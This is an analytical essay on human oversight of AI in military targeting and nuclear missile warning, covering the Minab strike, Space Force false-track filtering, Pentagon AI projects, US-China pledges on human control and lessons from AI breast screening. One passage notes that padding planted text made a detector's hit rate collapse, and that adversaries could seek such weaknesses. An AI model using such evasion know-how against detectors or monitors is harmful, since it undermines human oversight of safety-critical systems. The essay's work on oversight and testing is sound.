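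Much less is known about human review in the American strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. When the newspaper reported this, inquiries about whether a person had verified the target had received no official explanation.

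*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed people rather than AI for the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon AI projects, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the military had already lost some of the people who could review the software's output before it had the software.

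Keating cites Bloomberg reporting that Maven, the military's AI-supported targeting system, later received upgrades intended to make it recheck the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. Such a change would address outdated data, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone checked this target.

### Time, evidence and authority

The cases differ in how much time people had and in what they could have checked. Minab is not in the table because too little is known about its review.

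| Case | Time to decide | What could have exposed the error | Who raised a doubt or found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes | The ship's own data on altitude and identification code | Someone in the control room; a nearby ship's captain also saw no threat |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | The jet's later flight path, or a headquarters with a wider picture | Nobody, as far as is known |
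| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear | Friendly markings visible elsewhere in the group | A legal officer outside the ship |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Long enough to circulate a report and send aircraft | The intelligence behind the report | Officials, just before the operation |

More time helps only if someone uses it to examine the evidence. The people planning to board the Chinese ship had far more time than the Patriot crew, yet the error went uncorrected until the last moment. Rogers had less than four minutes, but an accurate altitude reading was available a few steps away. People who doubt an assessment also need to be able to delay action on it. On the Vincennes and in the Gettysburg's carrier group, the people who noticed something wrong did not decide whether to fire.

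Stanislav Petrov was better placed in 1983 because he knew that a new and unproven satellite system had produced the warning, and because his job was to judge it. An American warning crew also knows when software has raised an alert and can contact the sensor sites. But as the report moves up to commanders and then the president, each person is further from the raw data and may hear only that the crew has high confidence.

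A report could state which sensors had detected the event, whether they were working, and which conclusions came from software. This would add only seconds and would help a commander see what to check. The checking itself takes longer, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had neither the time nor the communications links to do it.

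## AI in missile warning: what is planned and how far the evidence carries over

The U.S. Space Force wants machine learning to sort the tracks from its satellites before a warning crew judges them. That would make missile warning more like breast screening, where researchers have measured the effects of such sorting.

### In use, tested and proposed

The main change already in use is FORGE, a new ground system meant to process data from every American warning satellite. The U.S. Space Force accepted its data processing for operations in September 2025, according to the service's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*. Sodders reports in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that by early 2027 FORGE should also support the squadron that keeps the round-the-clock missile watch. Sodders describes central processing and better displays, but no AI.

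The Space Force needs the new system because it is buying many more satellites. In July 2026 it ordered another 36 for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). Satellites in lower orbits can follow missiles for longer, including hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages FORGE, told Sodders that the old system could not process so much data on its own. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks.

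Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning software to remove false tracks, and the idea won an internal Space Force competition in 2022. Sodders, in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software learns from records of past tracks and uses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to classify new ones. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. The company's undated web page, *Ground Systems*, gives the figure as 70 per cent.

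The two workload figures are hard to reconcile. If 1,200 false alarms accompanied each real event, 6,500 events would include only about five real ones, but a crew at Buckley can see more missiles than that in one shift. At the 2025 rate of 500 real launches a month, the same ratio would mean about 14 false alarms a minute. Perhaps older software already rejects most of them before an operator sees them.

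How much the test result shows depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders doesn't report. If there were 1,200 false tracks for every real one, only about 83 were real. A filter that dropped 3.5 per cent of real launches would still have a one-in-twenty chance of dropping none of those 83. If half the tracks were real, even a drop rate of one in 10,000 would almost certainly have shown up. Either way, the archive can't include launches that the old system never tracked.

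Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Stengel said the system would still show the operator a doubtful track, marked as not looking like a real missile. But Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see, and Kane compares the software to a spam filter in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. Operators can correct a mistaken rejection only if they still see the track.

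The software was due to enter operational use in 2025, according to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, but neither Northrop nor the Space Force appears to have announced that it did. In November 2026, Agahi still described it as software that Northrop had been developing in 2024 and that could help "if successful". There is therefore public evidence that the software was tested, but not that it was fielded.

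In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, was still seeking bids for a more ambitious project, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The unit wants software that merges radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports, and produces alerts with confidence scores. New data must reach the display within five seconds. The alerts could go to an analyst who takes part in each decision, to a person who only supervises, or to a fully automated process. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as help for overworked missile defence crews. The call for bids doesn't mention nuclear attack. In February 2026 the same office asked industry for sensors that can tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on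 the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which they think is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Isabelle Williams, by contrast, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. The two views are compatible because Williams includes intelligence analysis and other work that affects how leaders interpret a warning, which is the kind of work that produced the false report about the Chinese ship.

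Much less is known about Russia and China, where improvements to American systems would not prevent a false alarm. When asked how other nuclear powers were using AI in their nuclear systems, Scharre and Depp first discussed progress on pledges of human control rather than any particular system. Neither country seems to have published figures on false tracks like the Space Force's, so outsiders can't tell whether Russian or Chinese crews already use such a filter or how well one works.

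### Arguments for and against

Anita McCorvey, the Space Force official whose team proposed the false-track software, wants to reduce what operators must read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision". Reducing their workload is the best-supported argument for AI in missile warning, because the software has at least passed a test on real tracks. The software might also keep crews from tiring of false alarms.

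Software that classifies tracks would do less to prevent false warnings that reach a commander. It might have helped when sunlight, the moon or falling debris looked like a missile, but it would not have stopped the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which arose downstream of the sensors, or those of March 1980 and January 1995, which began with real launches.

Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles and look for unusual readings that reveal a faulty sensor. Fault detection would be especially useful when a display shows no launches and officers need to know whether the satellite is working. But the software may not be able to identify a fault's cause. In a crisis, officers might suspect sabotage, so a report of a failed sensor could increase alarm as well as reduce it.

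Supporters also expect AI to combine data faster. That could matter a great deal in missile defence, where crews have seconds to assign interceptors. In nuclear warning, most of the delay comes from waiting for missiles to come within range of the ground radars and for officers to confer, and faster software does not shorten either wait. The new low-orbit satellites could provide a second look sooner, but they also detect heat, so their agreement with the older satellites would not meet the rule of independent confirmation.

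Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat. Operators have some of that context, and designers can supply more by feeding intelligence reports into the software, as the Defense Innovation Unit proposes. But if the software raises its confidence score because relations are tense, and a commander then also considers the tension, the same evidence counts twice.

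A score for the chance of a nuclear attack also gives false confidence, because engineers have no real attacks to check it against. The Defense Innovation Unit would favour bidders who can generate synthetic data, which would let them test the software on simulated attacks. Such tests measure how well the software recognises attacks that its designers imagined.

An adversary has good reason to choose an attack that the engineers who train warning software did not imagine. Stengel said that when a country changes or adds weapons, engineers have to add them to the software's training. A weapon kept secret until its first use would therefore be missing from that training.

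Williams adds that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. She also questions whether governments can still assume they can test such technology adequately. They probably can test how a system handles false tracks of ordinary launches, so this objection is much stronger against a system that assesses attacks than against Northrop's filter.

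### What the pledges on human control cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary contained a similar statement.

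The pledge of November 2026 sounds broader. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the U.S. treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) includes a fuller quotation, which adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

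Both pledges concern decisions to act, and neither mentions warning. A government could automate every step from the satellite to the confidence report and still keep the 2024 pledge, as long as a person decided whether to launch. The phrase "military decisions" in the 2026 pledge could cover classifying a track, but neither leader is likely to have meant that, because the pledge would then rule out the software that already chooses which detections reach an American crew. Russia joined neither pledge.

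Scharre and Depp call the 2024 statement a valuable first step. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now need agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Williams doubts that human control is a sufficient test. If leaders rely on an AI system's assessment, or have so little time that they must, it is unclear how much control they have.

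### How far the breast screening results carry over

Missile warning crews do two jobs, and breast screening resembles one of them much more than the other.

| | Breast screening | Ordinary missile launches | Nuclear attack on the homeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | About 6 cancers per 1,000 women | Perhaps 1 real launch per 1,200 false tracks | No case so far |
| Feedback on misses | Interval cancers over the next two years | Impacts and other sensors, usually much sooner | None |
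| Adversary | None | Sometimes | Yes, with strong reasons to deceive |
| Time to decide | No fixed deadline | Minutes | About three minutes for the crew's first judgement |
| Harm from a false alarm | Worry and further tests | Needless sheltering, sometimes injuries | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Harm from a miss | Later treatment, sometimes death | People under attack get no warning | Leaders and forces lose time to survive or respond |
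| Data for setting thresholds | Hundreds of cancers in a large trial | Thousands of launches a year | Simulated attacks only |

The Space Force could measure a filter's misses on ordinary launches more quickly than any screening programme can. If it kept every rejected track and compared them with launches known from radars, other satellites and impacts, it would soon find most of the errors. A filter that missed one launch in 1,000 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none of 3,000 launches. At the 2025 rate, crews would see that many in six months.

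Filtering out 80 per cent of false tracks might help reviewers less than it seems. If operators do face 1,200 false tracks for each launch, the filter would leave them with 240. Real launches would then make up 0.4 per cent of what they review, which is still less than the share of women with cancer in an unfiltered screening programme. The filter would save a great deal of work, but launches would still be rare enough to cause the low-prevalence effect.

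Experience with thresholds in breast screening applies directly to missile warning. A software upgrade to the mammography machines made one threshold wrong, and missile warning will go through many such changes as new satellites arrive. Groller said of FORGE that "by design we should never be done", so engineers will need to retest any filter each time the data change. They could use a fixed set of archived tracks, much as Ciurescu and colleagues recommend for mammograms.

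Detecting an attack on the homeland differs from screening for cancer because nobody can count missed attacks as the trials counted missed cancers. A tumour also doesn't change its appearance to get past the software. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, padding the planted text was enough to make the detector's hit rate collapse, and a state planning an attack could spend years looking for a similar weakness.

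The time limit matters more for follow-up checks than for the first look. Radiologists also read most mammograms quickly, but one who is unsure can send the case to a meeting, and the woman can have a biopsy. In missile warning, the closest equivalent to a biopsy is a radar detection, which may come only when the president is already deliberating.

The consequences of an error also make it hard to judge missile warning software the way trials judge screening software. A health service can defend a margin like MASAI's 20 per cent for interval cancers because it screens hundreds of thousands of women and can weigh a few late diagnoses against other benefits. No comparable margin exists for nuclear warning, where one error could outweigh all the work the software had ever saved.

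The evidence about how people respond to a machine's advice does carry over. Radiologists who were shown wrong grades often followed them, despite their training and a clear view of the image. The differences above give no reason to expect warning officers to be immune to this, and having less time to check the advice would probably make them rely on it more.

### Design lessons that survive

The case for having operators judge a track before they see the software's classification also applies to the confidence scores that the Defense Innovation Unit wants. People often change their answers after seeing a machine's answer, so the system should also record the operator's first judgement and pass it on unchanged.

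Keeping the sensors independent may be harder, because the new systems are meant to combine their data. Sodders reports that FORGE will eventually match ground radar data with satellite detections, which should improve tracking in normal use. But if one program processes both, a fault in it could make a false launch appear on both kinds of sensor, and the rule of independent confirmation would offer little protection. In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed the errors by checking the processed picture against data directly from the sensors. Commanders would keep that safeguard if each sensor still had its own route to them, with separate software. The Defense Innovation Unit also requires bidders to show where each piece of data came from, which would at least let a commander see when two reports share a source.

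Reviewing a sample of rejected tracks is practical at the Space Force's figures. Removing 80 per cent of 6,500 events would produce about 170 rejected tracks a day, so an analyst who checked one in twenty would look at eight or nine. But if the filter dropped one real launch a month, random checks alone would find one only about every twenty months. Comparing all rejected tracks with launches known from other sources would be faster, and the random sample could then catch launches that no other source had reported.

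Drills need targets that look real to both the sensors and the crew. The Space Force funded a project to provide such targets, called Paladin, in the same competition as the false-track software. Kane describes a satellite that would recreate various scenarios, stimulate sensors in space and on the ground, and test the operators' readiness. Unlike a simulation on a training computer, this would test the whole chain, including the communications links.

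It would also put simulated threats into the live system, as NORAD did before the false alarm of 1979. Officers would need a way to identify each test without relying on the network being tested, and the crew being tested could not have access to it. If engineers train the software on the same simulated attacks that instructors use to train the crews, both could fail together on a different attack, so separate teams should design the two sets.

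### Measuring the reviewers

None of the current plans sets a public standard for how well people must perform with the new software. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for bids limits the delay to five seconds and favours companies that have tested their software on realistic cases, but it does not limit how often an operator using the software may miss a threat or accept a false alarm. Paladin comes closest because it would test operators, but Kane gives no measure of success.

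The Nuclear Threat Initiative urges every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews are meant to make nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants governments to understand where AI is used and what weaknesses it may introduce. She argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that human judgement remains central.

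A fail-safe review could test that last assumption. Reviewers from outside the warning service could insert cases in which the software confidently labels a harmless track an attack, or a simulated attack harmless, and record how often crews catch the error. They could run the same cases with the software switched off to see whether crews had lost the ability to work without it. Recording hits and false alarms separately would show whether a crew had become better at judging tracks or only more cautious.

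To tell a crew that catches 90 per cent of the software's errors from one that catches 80 per cent, reviewers in such a study would need about 200 test cases for each. With one case per shift and two shifts a day, comparing crews' performance with and without the software would take about seven months. Seeing frequent errors would also make crews trust the software less than they normally do, so the results would probably overstate how well they catch its errors. A review could still find a serious weakness this way, and it would give governments a measure of crews' performance to consider alongside the promise that a human remains in control.
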